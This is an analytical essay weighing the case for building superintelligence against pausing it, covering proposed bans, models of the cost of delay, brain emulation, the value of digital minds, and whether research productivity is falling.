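A civilization that stops at narrow AI would still have to survive its dangers. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* gives the example of a hostile expert who wants to create a new bioweapon and needs a model with powerful biological abilities, but not a general one. The article predicts that the first society-wide dangers will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous field and mediocre in everything else. Without further limits, a policy of building many superhuman specialist AIs would produce such systems.

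Defenders reply that narrow AI does harm mainly when people misuse it, so governments can deal with the harm by controlling people, which is difficult but familiar. Aguirre would restrict what developers can release to the public, as governments restrict the details of nuclear weapons, because users can probably remove the safeguards from any system they are free to modify. Drexler expects AI services to help people detect and stop attacks as well as carry them out.

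Tools that speed up science can lower humanity's chance of reaching a great future. If narrow AI cut 1,000 years of work to 300 but raised the yearly risk from 0.1% to 0.5%, the chance of surviving until the work was done would fall from 37% to 22%. Roughly, the tools improve the odds of survival only if they speed up the work by a larger factor than they raise the yearly risk.

Developing superintelligence would probably involve building the same dangerous narrower AI tools, so their danger counts against both pursuing superintelligence and relying on narrower AI. But a superintelligence with good aims might end that danger. Without one, people would have to keep the danger under control themselves for as long as it took to realize humanity's long-term potential.

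## The case for building superintelligence later

Someone who wants governments to stop work on superintelligence today may still believe that humanity should build it one day. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, for example, argued for a global ban in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but they say in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* that they would consider it "a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds."

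They reconcile the two by arguing that haste would bring none of the benefits. They expect a superintelligence built in a rush to kill everyone, including the sick people its builders hoped to cure. They call "now or never" a "false dichotomy" and see the choice as between racing ahead and taking the time to do the job properly. Yudkowsky spent several years hoping to create AI as quickly as possible before he changed his mind.

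It is less clear in what sense they think superintelligence is necessary. The benefit they discuss in detail is medicine, and there they claim only that smarter-than-human AI could find cures far faster. They say gene therapy, cancer vaccines and narrow AI could all make progress during the wait, and dying people could have their brains preserved in the hope that later medicine will revive them. They may think that superhuman minds would be valuable in themselves, or that people without them would be too slow and vulnerable.

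### Bans with conditions and bans with dates

A much broader group took a similar position in the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. The signatories want "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and controllably, and until there is "strong public buy-in."

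More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, signed a statement calling for superintelligence not to be built for now, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the political strategist Steve Bannon among the signatories. The organizers' own polling found 64% in agreement and 5% in favor of carrying on as now, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

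The wording helps explain the breadth of support, because people who never want superintelligence can sign, and so can people who expect to want it in twenty years. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, insists that this is "not a call for a temporary pause" but for a global ban. The ban could still end if its conditions were met, which might happen in ten years or never. Nobody has said who would judge whether scientists agreed, or how much agreement would be enough.

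The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit whose members include the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, forcing AI laboratories to be more open, and spreading power across more companies and countries (Axios, *First look*, 2026). Rodriguez and Cox describe the plan as a deal between the United States and China that each country could verify, followed by a cautious decade in which researchers work out how to give AI the right aims.

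### What humanity could do while it waits

Impatience with a delay often comes from the belief that the world will stagnate or collapse without advanced AI. A 2023 essay on LessWrong, a forum where people have long debated the risks of AI, challenged that belief by listing other things to look forward to, including cheap nuclear and solar power, genetic engineering, private spaceflight, longer lives, new cities with new laws, and prediction markets, where people bet on the effects of policies. The essay did not claim that such a future was likely, only that humanity could prosper for a while without general AI. A world that had achieved even a few of these things would also be better placed to build general AI safely. In the comments, the writer agreed that a good future eventually needs general AI, and objected only to the short deadlines people attach to that idea.

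Many commenters found the list too optimistic. One of its examples was dath ilan, a fictional planet Yudkowsky invented, where the average person shares his main personality traits. Critics replied that a story is not evidence about Earth. Others said that populations will shrink and age, leaving fewer people to have new ideas and more old people to look after. They also said that spaceflight depends heavily on government money, and that nobody can tell whether a treatment for aging works until the people who took it have grown old. One commenter expected the next sixty years or more to be like the last sixty, but with more regulation and an older population, and said that a permanent ban would mean choosing death for probably everyone now alive.

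Most of these objections are about how much life would improve in the next few decades. That matters a great deal to people who hope to see the improvements, but a century of slow progress would make little difference to the far future if humanity survives it intact. The point about population is more serious, because a society with ever fewer researchers might be no better prepared for superintelligence after a century than it is today. The commenter who predicted sixty dull years also thought that human-level AI could solve everything on the list except the medical problems. If so, humanity could delay superintelligence without giving up much besides medical progress.

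Another commenter partly defended the essay, arguing that a world that had managed to stop such a profitable technology would have shown that it could coordinate. Its other coordination problems should then look easier too. That is reasonable, but it gives reason for hope only once the world has agreed to stop.

### What a delay costs the far future

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) begins with an apparent argument for haste. If the Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, has about 10¹³ stars, and ten billion people could live around each, then more than ten trillion possible lives are lost for every second that humanity delays settling it.

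Bostrom nevertheless concludes that safety matters far more than speed, because any realistic delay is tiny compared with the billions of years that galaxies last. He estimates that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

Waiting also puts some galaxies permanently out of reach, because space is expanding. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that about 20 billion galaxies are still within reach of anything traveling at the speed of light, and that about three slip away each year. The reachable volume shrinks by one part in five billion a year, so waiting a million years would lose about 0.02% of it, and losing 1% would take 50 million years. The proportions are nearly the same for any spacecraft traveling faster than 2% of the speed of light. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, had already used the yearly figure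 to argue against "a grand strategy of haste."

Humanity loses access to about one five-billionth of its reachable galaxies each year, so a delay of 10,000 years would lose 0.0002% of them. Suppose that humanity has a 50% chance of a great future worth V if it builds superintelligence now, and a 51% chance if it waits 10,000 years. Building now is worth 0.5V. Waiting is worth 0.51 × 0.999998V, or about 0.509999V. The gain from the extra percentage point is about ten thousand times the loss from the delay, and the delay would have to last about 100 million years to cancel it out. Stars also burn fuel while people wait, but by Bostrom's estimate, cutting existential risk by at most a thousandth of a percentage point would make up for 10,000 years of that.

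Ord assumes that the expansion of space will keep accelerating, as the standard cosmological model predicts, and says the analysis needs to be redone if it does not. The calculation also gives every life the same weight, regardless of when it is lived. Bostrom thinks his conclusion survives some discounting of the future, but a delay this long can be justified only if the discount rate is very low. At a rate of only 0.01% a year, waiting 10,000 years would reduce the value by 63%.

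The larger omission is the danger of waiting. At the Stern Review's yearly extinction risk of 0.1%, humanity would almost certainly die out before gaining the extra percentage point. A rise from 50% to 51% justifies a wait of only about 20 years at that risk, or about 2,000 years if the yearly risk is 0.001%. The decision depends almost entirely on how dangerous the world is without superintelligence and how much safer waiting would make the launch, and hardly at all on the galaxies lost by waiting.

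*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the risk from launching AI against the risk from other dangers while humanity waits. In this model, humanity should keep waiting as long as another year of safety work raises the chance of a successful launch by a larger proportion than a year of other dangers lowers the chance of surviving to attempt it. If the risk from AI falls at a steady rate r and the yearly risk from everything else is h, the best time to launch is when the risk from AI has fallen to h/(h + r).

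Suppose that p is 50%, that safety research cuts the remaining risk by 10% a year, and that h is 0.1%. The best time to build superintelligence is then about 38 years from now, when the risk from AI has fallen to 0.9%. If research cuts the risk by only 2% a year, the best time is about 117 years away, and the remaining risk is nearly 5%. Binder was surprised at how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent. These delays are long by political standards but far shorter than 10,000 years.

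By the same reasoning, the plan to wait until 2040 is worthwhile even if it raises a 50% chance of success to only 50.7%, because fourteen years at a yearly risk of 0.1% lowers humanity's chance of survival by about 1.4%.

The case for delay assumes that waiting makes AI safer. Bostrom lists several ways it might not. Work could move to less scrupulous developers or into secret military programs. Computer hardware could keep improving during a ban, so that AI advanced explosively once the ban ended. And if a pause came too early and seemed pointless, people might refuse to pause later, when it would do more good.

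### If only people now alive count

A 10,000-year delay would leave the far future with 0.0002% fewer galaxies. People now alive would miss everything superintelligence could have given them, unless something else kept them alive until then. Bostrom argued in 2003 that if nobody now living will benefit from the settlement of space, extinction is bad for them mainly because it cuts their lives short, by about 40 years on average. But if they have even a 1% chance of surviving to enjoy it, the potential gain could be enormous, and they have a strong reason to want technology to advance quickly.

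He quantifies this in his 2026 paper, assuming that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and would have 1,400 if it kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If launching it kills everyone with probability x, it lengthens the average life as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, so x can be as high as 97%. When people can also choose to wait, the harm from each year of delay is ordinary deaths rather than existential risk. With a starting risk of 50% that research again cuts by 10% a year, his formula gives a wait of about nine years and a launch at a risk of 19%. With the same assumptions about AI, the far-future calculation gave a wait of 38 years and a risk of 0.9%.

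Few people would fully accept the reasoning behind the 97% figure, because it averages lifespans and so treats very long lives for some people as compensation for billions of early deaths. Bostrom notes that the 97% could equally be the share of the population that dies. The formula would then approve a launch that was certain to kill 97% of people, so long as the other 3% lived for 1,400 years. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says that his models do not support any particular policy, and that he has left the interests of future generations for later work.

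Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest once developers have the actual system to study, so he would move quickly until then and pause for some months or a few years before putting it to full use. Yudkowsky and Soares want everyone to stop well before that point. Bostrom's plan depends on somebody stopping just when the benefits of superintelligence are closest, and he admits that today's leading company is only a few months ahead.

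Success in medicine would bring the two sides closer together. Bostrom says that if people became confident that treatments available within five years would slow aging by 90%, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, because most people now alive could expect to live to see it. Yudkowsky and Soares hope for such treatments when they urge people to pursue cures without superintelligence.

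### Whether a delay would end

Bostrom also warns that a brief moratorium could become a permanent ban. People tend to put off frightening things, and they may do so at each new launch date. Even decision-makers with consistent preferences might never launch, because each generation of them may be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few decades. Setting a date, as the AI Futures Project does, would not by itself prevent indefinite delay.

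Bostrom thinks competition would probably end most delays in building superintelligence, since a company or country that pauses has a reason to resume once others catch up. He worries more about delays controlled by a single dominant power or an international body with wide discretion. This is a problem for advocates of a global ban, because the enforcement that makes a ban effective also removes the rivals who would have ended it.

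Bostrom gives no historical example of a delay that became permanent in this way. In 1974, biologists agreed to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different species. The next year, at a conference in Asilomar, California, they decided that most of the work could resume under safety rules. They were a small profession, and they wanted to get back to work. Many countries banned cloning human babies after Dolly the sheep was born, and those bans have mostly lasted, but hardly anyone has pressed to lift them. Many powerful people would press for superintelligence, so permanent abandonment by accident seems less likely than Bostrom's list might suggest. It would be more likely if the stigma that Bostrom feared in 2023 took hold.

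How much the danger of a permanent delay matters depends on the chance of a great future if superintelligence is built now. Suppose that chance is 50% and waiting raises it to 70%. Suppose too that humanity would have an 18% chance without superintelligence, the figure for a thousand years of work that had an even chance of being within human ability. Delay is then better as long as the chance that it becomes permanent is below about 38%. If waiting raised the chance of a great future only to 51%, the limit would be about 3%. Someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares might put the chance at 5% at best if superintelligence is built now, and should then prefer even a permanent delay.

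## How much of the achievable value needs superhuman or digital minds

If a delay in building superintelligence became permanent, the loss would depend on how much larger or better the future could have been with superhuman minds in it. The best-known estimates of the future's size come from Bostrom's 2013 paper classifying existential catastrophes. He gives some in lives and others in years of life, so the table converts them all to hundred-year lives.

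| Future | Lives | Multiple of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Humans stay on Earth | 10¹⁶ | |
| Biological humans settle the reachable universe | 10³² | 10¹⁶ |
| Emulated human minds fill the reachable universe | 10⁵² | 10²⁰ |

The figure for Earth assumes that a billion people live here at a time for another billion years. For settlement, Bostrom counts all the matter within about 15 billion light-years and supposes that one star in a thousand has a planet where a billion people could live for a billion years. That gives about 10¹⁶ planets, so the first multiple is just the number of new Earths. He admits that several of these inputs are debatable, but an error of a few orders of magnitude is small compared with a factor of 10¹⁶. On the same assumptions, the settlers' galaxy, with about 100 billion stars, would hold about 10²⁴ lives.

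The largest figure comes from assuming that efficient computers around a star could perform 10⁴² operations per second, that a human brain needs 10¹⁷, and that stars last five billion years on average. The computers around each star could then run 10²⁵ minds at once. If a brain instead needs 10¹⁹ operations per second, the total falls from 10⁵² lives to 10⁵⁰.

Neither multiple depends on superhuman thought. The first comes from spreading out, and the second from running ordinary human minds on computers.

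The second multiple also depends heavily on how Bostrom sets up the comparison. The Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, so 10²⁵ minds would get about 40 watts each, roughly twice what a living brain uses. His digital minds outnumber his biological people because they use all of a star's light, while the biological people live on planets. People in artificial habitats could use much more of that light than people on planets. At ten billion people per star, which Bostrom assumed in 2003, digital minds would multiply the future population by 10¹⁵. If each person needed a thousand tonnes of habitat, the rocky planets of a system like ours could supply enough material for about 10¹⁹ people, and the multiple would shrink to 10⁶.

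If every life counts equally and digital lives count as much as biological ones, settlers without digital minds have realized at most a millionth of the achievable value, however happy they are. But they might be able to make digital minds without building a superintelligence.

### Whether humans could emulate a brain by themselves

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes emulating a brain from simulating it. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary left out, it would probably make something up.

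Emulating a brain takes a map of its wiring, recordings of its activity, and a computer model that fits both. The mapping is going well. In September 2026, researchers at Google and the Janelia Research Campus published the complete wiring of a male fruit fly's central nervous system. The map took about a decade and covers more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections (Leong, *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*, 2026). A human brain has 86 billion neurons, about half a million times as many. The largest piece of human brain mapped at this level of detail is about a cubic millimeter, or 0.00007% of the whole (State of Brain Emulation Report, *Research Report*, 2025).

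Cost is the main obstacle to mapping larger brains. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first complete map of an animal's wiring, that of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron, and that recent work on fish larvae costs about $100 per neuron. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Most of the expense is human labor, because people have to correct the software that traces each neuron through millions of images. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) describes a new tracing program from Google that cuts this labor by a factor of about 80. Schons now thinks a mouse brain could be mapped for about $100 million in five years. In 2023, the Wellcome Trust estimated that proofreading alone would cost $7 billion to $21 billion for a mouse brain. Simple scaling from Schons's mouse estimate gives about $100 billion for a first human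 map.

Recording brain activity is much further behind. Nobody has recorded the firing of every neuron in any animal's brain. The best attempt, on *C. elegans*, recorded about half of the worm's 300 or so neurons for a few minutes while it was held still. Critics of brain emulation often cite the worm because its wiring has been known for decades, yet there is still no convincing emulation of it. Schons replies that a crawling worm is unusually hard to record because its head swings about faster than current software can follow. This explains the failure but doesn't solve the problem, and he expects complete recordings of mammal brains to remain out of reach for a long time. Researchers would have to infer how neurons behave from their structure and chemistry, which he calls speculative.

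Existing models show how much a wiring map leaves out. In March 2026, the startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks, grooms itself and feeds, and called it a brain upload. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, explains that such work has to make assumptions because a wiring map gives the connections between cells and the number of contacts, but not the strength of the signals or how learning changes them. A fly model published in 2024 by researchers at Berkeley filled these gaps with rough guesses, such as the same firing threshold for every neuron. Even so, when the researchers stimulated the virtual cells that taste sugar, the activity spread to the neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts. They tested the model's predictions on live flies, and some held up while others failed.

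Hobbyists have since used the new fly map to play the video game *Doom*. This is weaker evidence because, as IlSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM* points out, the programmers chose which neurons would move the player and fire the gun.

Work at human scale relies on even bolder guesses. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University ran a model with 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, 120 times slower than real time. They inferred the wiring from an MRI scan, which cannot show individual cells. *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (The Transmitter, November 2026) reported on a plan to train a model of the human brain on five years of new data, and on doubts about whether it is feasible. If the model only learned to match that data, it would be a simulation.

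Computing power looks like the easiest part of simulating a human brain. Schons estimates that a simple model would need about 20,000 GPUs, and that the difficulty would be moving data between them fast enough.

Learning is harder to emulate, and most models cannot form memories because they keep the strength of every connection fixed. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 forum post, treats the rules by which connections change over hours and days as the critical unknown. Researchers have to destroy tissue to see its connections in detail, so they cannot watch the same connections change. The post suggests growing neurons in the laboratory, stimulating them, and measuring the results at set times. A million measurements might cost $100 million, and a hundred million might cost $5 billion to $10 billion. The writer estimated these costs with an AI model's help,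 and nobody knows how many measurements would be enough.

If researchers first succeed with an animal that has fewer than a million neurons, Schons expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He says the human date could easily slip by 20 to 50 years. Even the late 2090s would be soon by the standards of this debate. At the Stern Review's yearly risk of 0.1%, humanity would have about a 93% chance of surviving until then. Progress has been slow partly because few people work on emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide pursue it directly.

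A superintelligence would speed up whole brain emulation. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that it could produce a human emulation in about a year, because tracing neurons would become almost free. It would still have to preserve, stain and scan the tissue, and test its methods on mice. It would therefore save decades, which is little compared with the millions of years a mature civilization might last. If there is a barrier that humans cannot get past, it is most likely in working out the brain's learning rules, but the known obstacles there are missing data and expensive experiments.

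Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic, built from many people's data and lacking any particular person's memories. That would disappoint anyone who hopes to live on as an emulation, but the 10⁵² lives need only be human minds of some kind. Errors are a more serious worry, because an emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might drift into miserable states that no living brain can reach, and copying it would then multiply the misery.

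### Emulations that think faster than people

Emulations could run faster than human brains. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, expect digital minds with humanlike abilities to think thousands of times faster than people, and perhaps millions, if they have enough hardware. An emulated physicist running ten thousand times faster would live through a century of research in under four days. Such an emulation would be a speed superintelligence, one of the three forms of superintelligence Bostrom describes, so a civilization that wanted emulations but not superintelligence would have to limit their speed.

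The limit would barely reduce the total years of life. As Bostrom notes, a software mind can live the same number of subjective years by running fast for a short time or slowly for a long time. The total depends on the amount of computing, and a star could supply enough to run either 10²⁵ minds at normal speed or 10²¹ minds at ten thousand times that speed.

Enforcing the limit would be much harder, since anyone who broke it would gain an advantage. Even at normal speed, 10²⁵ minds around one star might form a collective superintelligence if they pooled their memories, as a million human-level AIs might. A large population alone cannot count as a superintelligence. Otherwise the settlers' galaxy, with 10¹⁷ biological people at any one time, would qualify too, and almost any great future would contain superintelligence by definition.

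### What superhuman minds would add in themselves

Even if emulations could fill the universe with human minds, some other kind of mind might be worth more. Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways in which digital minds could get more well-being out of the same resources than humans do. Most of them have nothing to do with intelligence. Digital minds could be quick to copy, run fast, and need few resources to stay alive. Designers could give them unusually strong preferences, or ones that are very easy to satisfy, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist. Designers could also make them happy more often, or happier than any human brain can be.

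Shulman and Bostrom's argument that digital minds could be happier than humans starts from evolution. An animal can lose all its future offspring in a few seconds in a fire, but no single meal or mating could gain it as much. Evolution would therefore have favored making the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures. Engineers designing digital minds would not have to keep that imbalance. Ordinary emulations of human minds could benefit too, although Shulman and Bostrom warn that drastic changes to a human mind might destroy the person or something we value in human nature.

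*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that the original paper conflates two claims, that each digital mind could benefit more than a human and that there could be far more digital minds than humans. The distinction matters for whether superintelligence is necessary. Ordinary digital minds would be enough to increase the number of minds, while increasing how much each one benefits might require superhuman minds, but only if intelligence is part of what makes a life go well.

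Some theories of what makes a life good imply that the best futures need superhuman minds. Many philosophers think that knowledge, achievement, friendship and virtue make a life better apart from any pleasure they bring. Shulman and Bostrom point out that digital minds could have these goods to a degree that humans cannot, for example by carrying out vast projects without losing interest or by never doing anything wrong. If understanding physics is good in itself, a mind that understood physics no human could follow would have more of that good. Someone who cares more about the greatest heights any mind reaches than about the total should conclude that the best futures need superintelligence, because digital copies of ordinary people would not raise those heights.

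The other possible reason is size. Suppose that a mind with *c* times the computing power of a human brain has *c*ᵅ times the well-being. If α is 1.1, a mind a million times our size gets about four times as much well-being from each unit of computing, so a universe of human-sized minds would achieve about a quarter of the possible value. If α is 1.5, the large mind gets a thousand times as much per unit, and human-sized minds achieve 0.1% of the possible value. If α is below 1, tiny minds get the most per unit, and superintelligence would waste resources. Nobody knows α. Shulman and Bostrom find it slightly suspicious that minds of exactly our size should be best, unless our idea of well-being is tied to human experience. Their suspicion is reasonable, but it doesn't favor large minds over small ones. A mind could also be large because it feels a great deal, without being good at solving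 problems.

If superhuman minds turn out to be much more valuable than human ones, humans would not have to give up everything for them. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving all resources to humans, all to digital minds, and 0.01% to humans with the rest to digital minds. On a view that just adds up well-being, the third option is 99.99% as good as giving digital minds everything. They guess that ordinary humans would also find it at least 90% as good as having everything themselves, because 0.01% of the reachable universe is tens of thousands of galaxies. They consider it harder to ensure that much more capable minds keep to such an agreement.

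### If digital minds or extra lives count for little

Someone who thinks software cannot be conscious should give the 10⁵² figure no weight. On that view, all the achievable value lies in biological settlement, and superintelligence can only be a means of reaching or protecting it. Superintelligence could also destroy all of that value if unconscious machines replaced biological life. Emulation research does not show whether software can be conscious, because a perfect emulation would behave like a conscious person whether or not it was one.

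Doubt about whether digital minds matter morally has little effect on a calculation of expected value. If there is a 1% chance that they matter as much as we do, they still account for almost all of the expected lives, and biological lives would make up the majority only if that chance fell below about one in 10²⁰. Bostrom acknowledges that extremely small chances raise unresolved problems for such calculations. A more cautious person might divide resources between digital and biological minds, much as Shulman and Bostrom suggest.

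The calculation also assumes that every additional life adds as much value as the last. If value instead grows with the logarithm of the number of lives, the three futures are worth 16, 32 and 52, and biological settlement achieves 62% of the maximum. The settlers' galaxy, worth 24, achieves 46%, which is a serious shortfall but a much smaller loss than extinction.

Others deny that we have any reason to create happy people. In the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan, morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". On that view, the vast populations are irrelevant, though superintelligence could still greatly benefit people alive today by lengthening their lives. Shulman and Bostrom object that a strict version of the view would give us no moral reason to protect future generations from climate change, and they expect most people to reject that version. A milder version gives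 extra weight to existing people without ignoring everyone else.

The philosopher Robert Adams, whom Bostrom quotes, values the future as the continuation of projects that humans already share, such as the search for knowledge, the arts and a more just society. He thinks this continuity matters as well as total well-being. Human settlers who carried on these projects for a billion years would achieve most of what he values. Superhuman minds might carry them further, but minds with no interest in them would end them, however much those minds enjoyed themselves.

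## Whether science done by humans would stall

A thousand years is only a guess at how long humans would need to reach technological maturity without superintelligence. They might need a few centuries, or progress might slow so much that they never got there. Economists have given some reason to fear such a slowdown, because research productivity seems to have been falling for decades.

### More researchers for the same progress

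*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) is the standard evidence. It treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity. It counts researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so that higher salaries alone do not look like more research. If growth holds steady while the number of researchers rises, each researcher must be contributing less.

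The best-known example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. The chip industry kept up this pace for decades, but doing so now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

Some growth theorists had argued that research on any one product was as productive as ever, and that overall research productivity only appeared to fall because a growing economy spreads its researchers over more products. Bloom, Jones and colleagues therefore studied particular industries, products and firms, as Jones explained in slides for the National Bureau of Economic Research, and found research productivity falling in all of them. For the United States as a whole, they estimate that it halves about every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort in that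 time to keep income per person growing at a steady rate.

One explanation is that knowledge accumulates, so researchers have to learn more before they can add anything, but they still retire after about forty years of work. A mind that could read and remember everything would not have this problem, which is a reason to expect superintelligence to do much better.

### What happens if the number of researchers grows, stays constant or shrinks

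The usual model of these findings is a single equation:

growth rate of A = αS/A^β

Here A is the level of technology, meaning how much an economy can produce from given resources, and S is the number of researchers. α reflects how effective research is in general, and β reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were zero, a fixed number of researchers would produce constant percentage growth forever. Bloom and colleagues estimate β at about 3.1 for the American economy.

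The growth rate of A is (dA/dt)/A, so the equation rearranges to A^(β−1) dA = αS dt. Integrating both sides gives

A^β = A₀^β + αβ × (all research done since the start),

where A₀ is today's level. Technology therefore depends on the total amount of research people have ever done, with steeply diminishing returns. Doubling A takes 2^β times as much accumulated research, which is 8.6 times as much when β is 3.1.

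If the number of researchers grows by n per year, A^β eventually grows at the same rate, so A grows at n/β. Research effort that doubles every 13 years grows by about 5.3% a year, which makes technology grow by about 1.7% a year. But the number of researchers cannot keep doubling on one planet. UNESCO counted nearly nine million full-time researchers in 2018, and at that rate everyone on Earth would be a researcher in about 130 years.

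If the number of researchers stays constant, growth slows but never stops. After t years, technology is (1 + βgt)^(1/β) times today's level, where g is today's growth rate, so for large t technology rises in proportion to t^(1/β). The table uses g = 1% and β = 3.1, and also shows humanity's chance of surviving that long at two levels of yearly risk.

| Years | Technology relative to today | Chance of surviving at 0.1% yearly risk | Chance of surviving at 0.001% yearly risk |
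|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.6 | 90% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 37% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 6.4 | 1 in 22,000 | 90% |
| 1,000,000 | 28 | effectively zero | 1 in 22,000 |

These multiples are larger than they may look. World income per person has risen only a little more than tenfold since 1820, when the fastest way to cross an ocean was by sailing ship. With a constant number of researchers, another tenfold rise would take about 41,000 years. Humanity would have a 67% chance of surviving that long if the yearly risk of extinction were 0.001%, and almost no chance if it were 0.1%.

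If the number of researchers shrinks by a constant percentage η every year, all the research that anyone will ever do adds up to a finite amount, and technology approaches a ceiling:

A_max/A₀ = (1 + βg/η)^(1/β)

When g and η are both 1%, the ceiling is about 1.6 times today's level. The table shows the same figure for a hundred years of constant effort, because a workforce that shrinks by 1% a year forever does as much research in total as today's workforce would do in a century.

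### An emptying planet

Populations may shrink, and knowledge could then stop growing. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, studied several growth models with a falling population. In all of them, knowledge and living standards level off while the population gradually disappears, which he calls the "Empty Planet" result. If growth starts at 1% and the population falls by 1% a year, income per person ends up 60 to 90% higher than today, and technology gets halfway to its ceiling in 85 to 133 years. Even in the older models where ideas never get harder to find (β = 0), income per person levels off at about 2.7 times today's level.

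A fall of 1% a year is a plausible assumption. Jones cites United Nations figures from 2019 that put fertility at 1.6 births per woman in Germany and 1.3 in Italy and Spain. A population needs slightly more than two births per woman to replace itself, and if the whole world had Germany's rate, its population would eventually shrink by roughly 0.9% a year.

The world as a whole has not reached that point. Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026), a report on the UN's projections, gives about 2.2 births per woman worldwide and a peak of 10.3 billion people in the 2080s, although 63 countries are already past their own peak. ThePrint's *Global peak, ageing population & low fertility rates* reports that the UN now puts the chance of a peak this century at 80%, up from 30% a decade earlier. The energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects less growth, and its *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term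 energy demand* (2026) says the population could peak at 8.9 billion as early as 2053.

None of these projections goes far enough to show whether the population would keep falling, and technology has a ceiling only if it does. Eight billion people shrinking by 1% a year would be down to one person in about 2,300 years. So either the population stops falling and technology starts to climb again without limit, or humanity dies out, which is a worse problem than stagnation. A population that settled at one billion with the same share of researchers would still make progress, but eight times more slowly than one of eight billion. Jones himself stresses the difference between a small population and a shrinking one.

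He also says his results are not a forecast, and lists several things that could prevent an empty planet. AI might produce enough ideas to make up for the missing people, death rates might fall to almost nothing, or groups with many children might come to make up most of the population. His example of such a group is the ultraorthodox community in Israel, where women have averaged more than seven children in recent decades.

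One of Jones's results is more worrying. He compares the number of children people choose to have with the number that would be best for their family line, counting the benefit everyone gets from the new people's ideas. If a government starts to encourage births early, population and income can both grow forever. If it waits until technological growth has fallen to about 0.1% a year, even the best policy lets the population dwindle, because additional people would add too few ideas to seem worth the effort of raising them. But that policy is best only by the preferences of families who care less about distant generations than about their own. Anyone who wanted humanity to realize its long-term potential would choose to keep the population up, and the model allows that.

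People can also lose knowledge. Jones mentions Tasmania, where an isolated population's technology declined over thousands of years. If research adds 1% a year to technology today and forgetting removes 0.1%, then even with a constant number of researchers, technology would stop improving at about 2.1 times today's level, because they would be spending all their time relearning what others had forgotten. Jones thinks our ways of storing knowledge may be good enough to prevent this. The threat is probably greater over a million years than over a thousand.

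### Whether ideas are really getting harder to find

All these calculations depend on β, and some economists doubt that the evidence for a high β measures how hard ideas are to find. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, compared firms' research spending, patents and growth over four decades. They found that firms now get more patents per unit of research than they used to, and that the link between a firm's patents and its productivity growth has stayed fairly steady, but that the growth firms achieve apart from their patents has declined.

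The Asterisk magazine essay *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell. If so, adding researchers would help the economy less than Bloom and colleagues imply. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* makes the same point about AI researchers. But this would be good news for human science, because a civilization that wanted to cure aging could use a discovery even if no one had found a way to grow a company with it.

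Patents are an imperfect count of ideas, since a firm can split one invention into several applications. Their steady link with productivity is some evidence that the average patent has not come to represent less innovation. Still, transistor density and crop yields measure progress more directly than patents do, and Bloom and colleagues' case studies used measures like these.

The quality of discoveries may also have changed. Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* in 2023 that papers and patents had become less disruptive, a finding that first appeared in *The decline of disruptive science and technology* (2021). They scored each work from −1 to 1 based on citations in the five years after its publication. The score approaches 1 if later authors cite the work but not the sources it built on, since the work has apparently replaced them, and −1 if they cite both, since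 the work has consolidated existing knowledge. The average score fell for both papers and patents, fastest in the early decades, and for patents it began to level off between 2000 and 2005.

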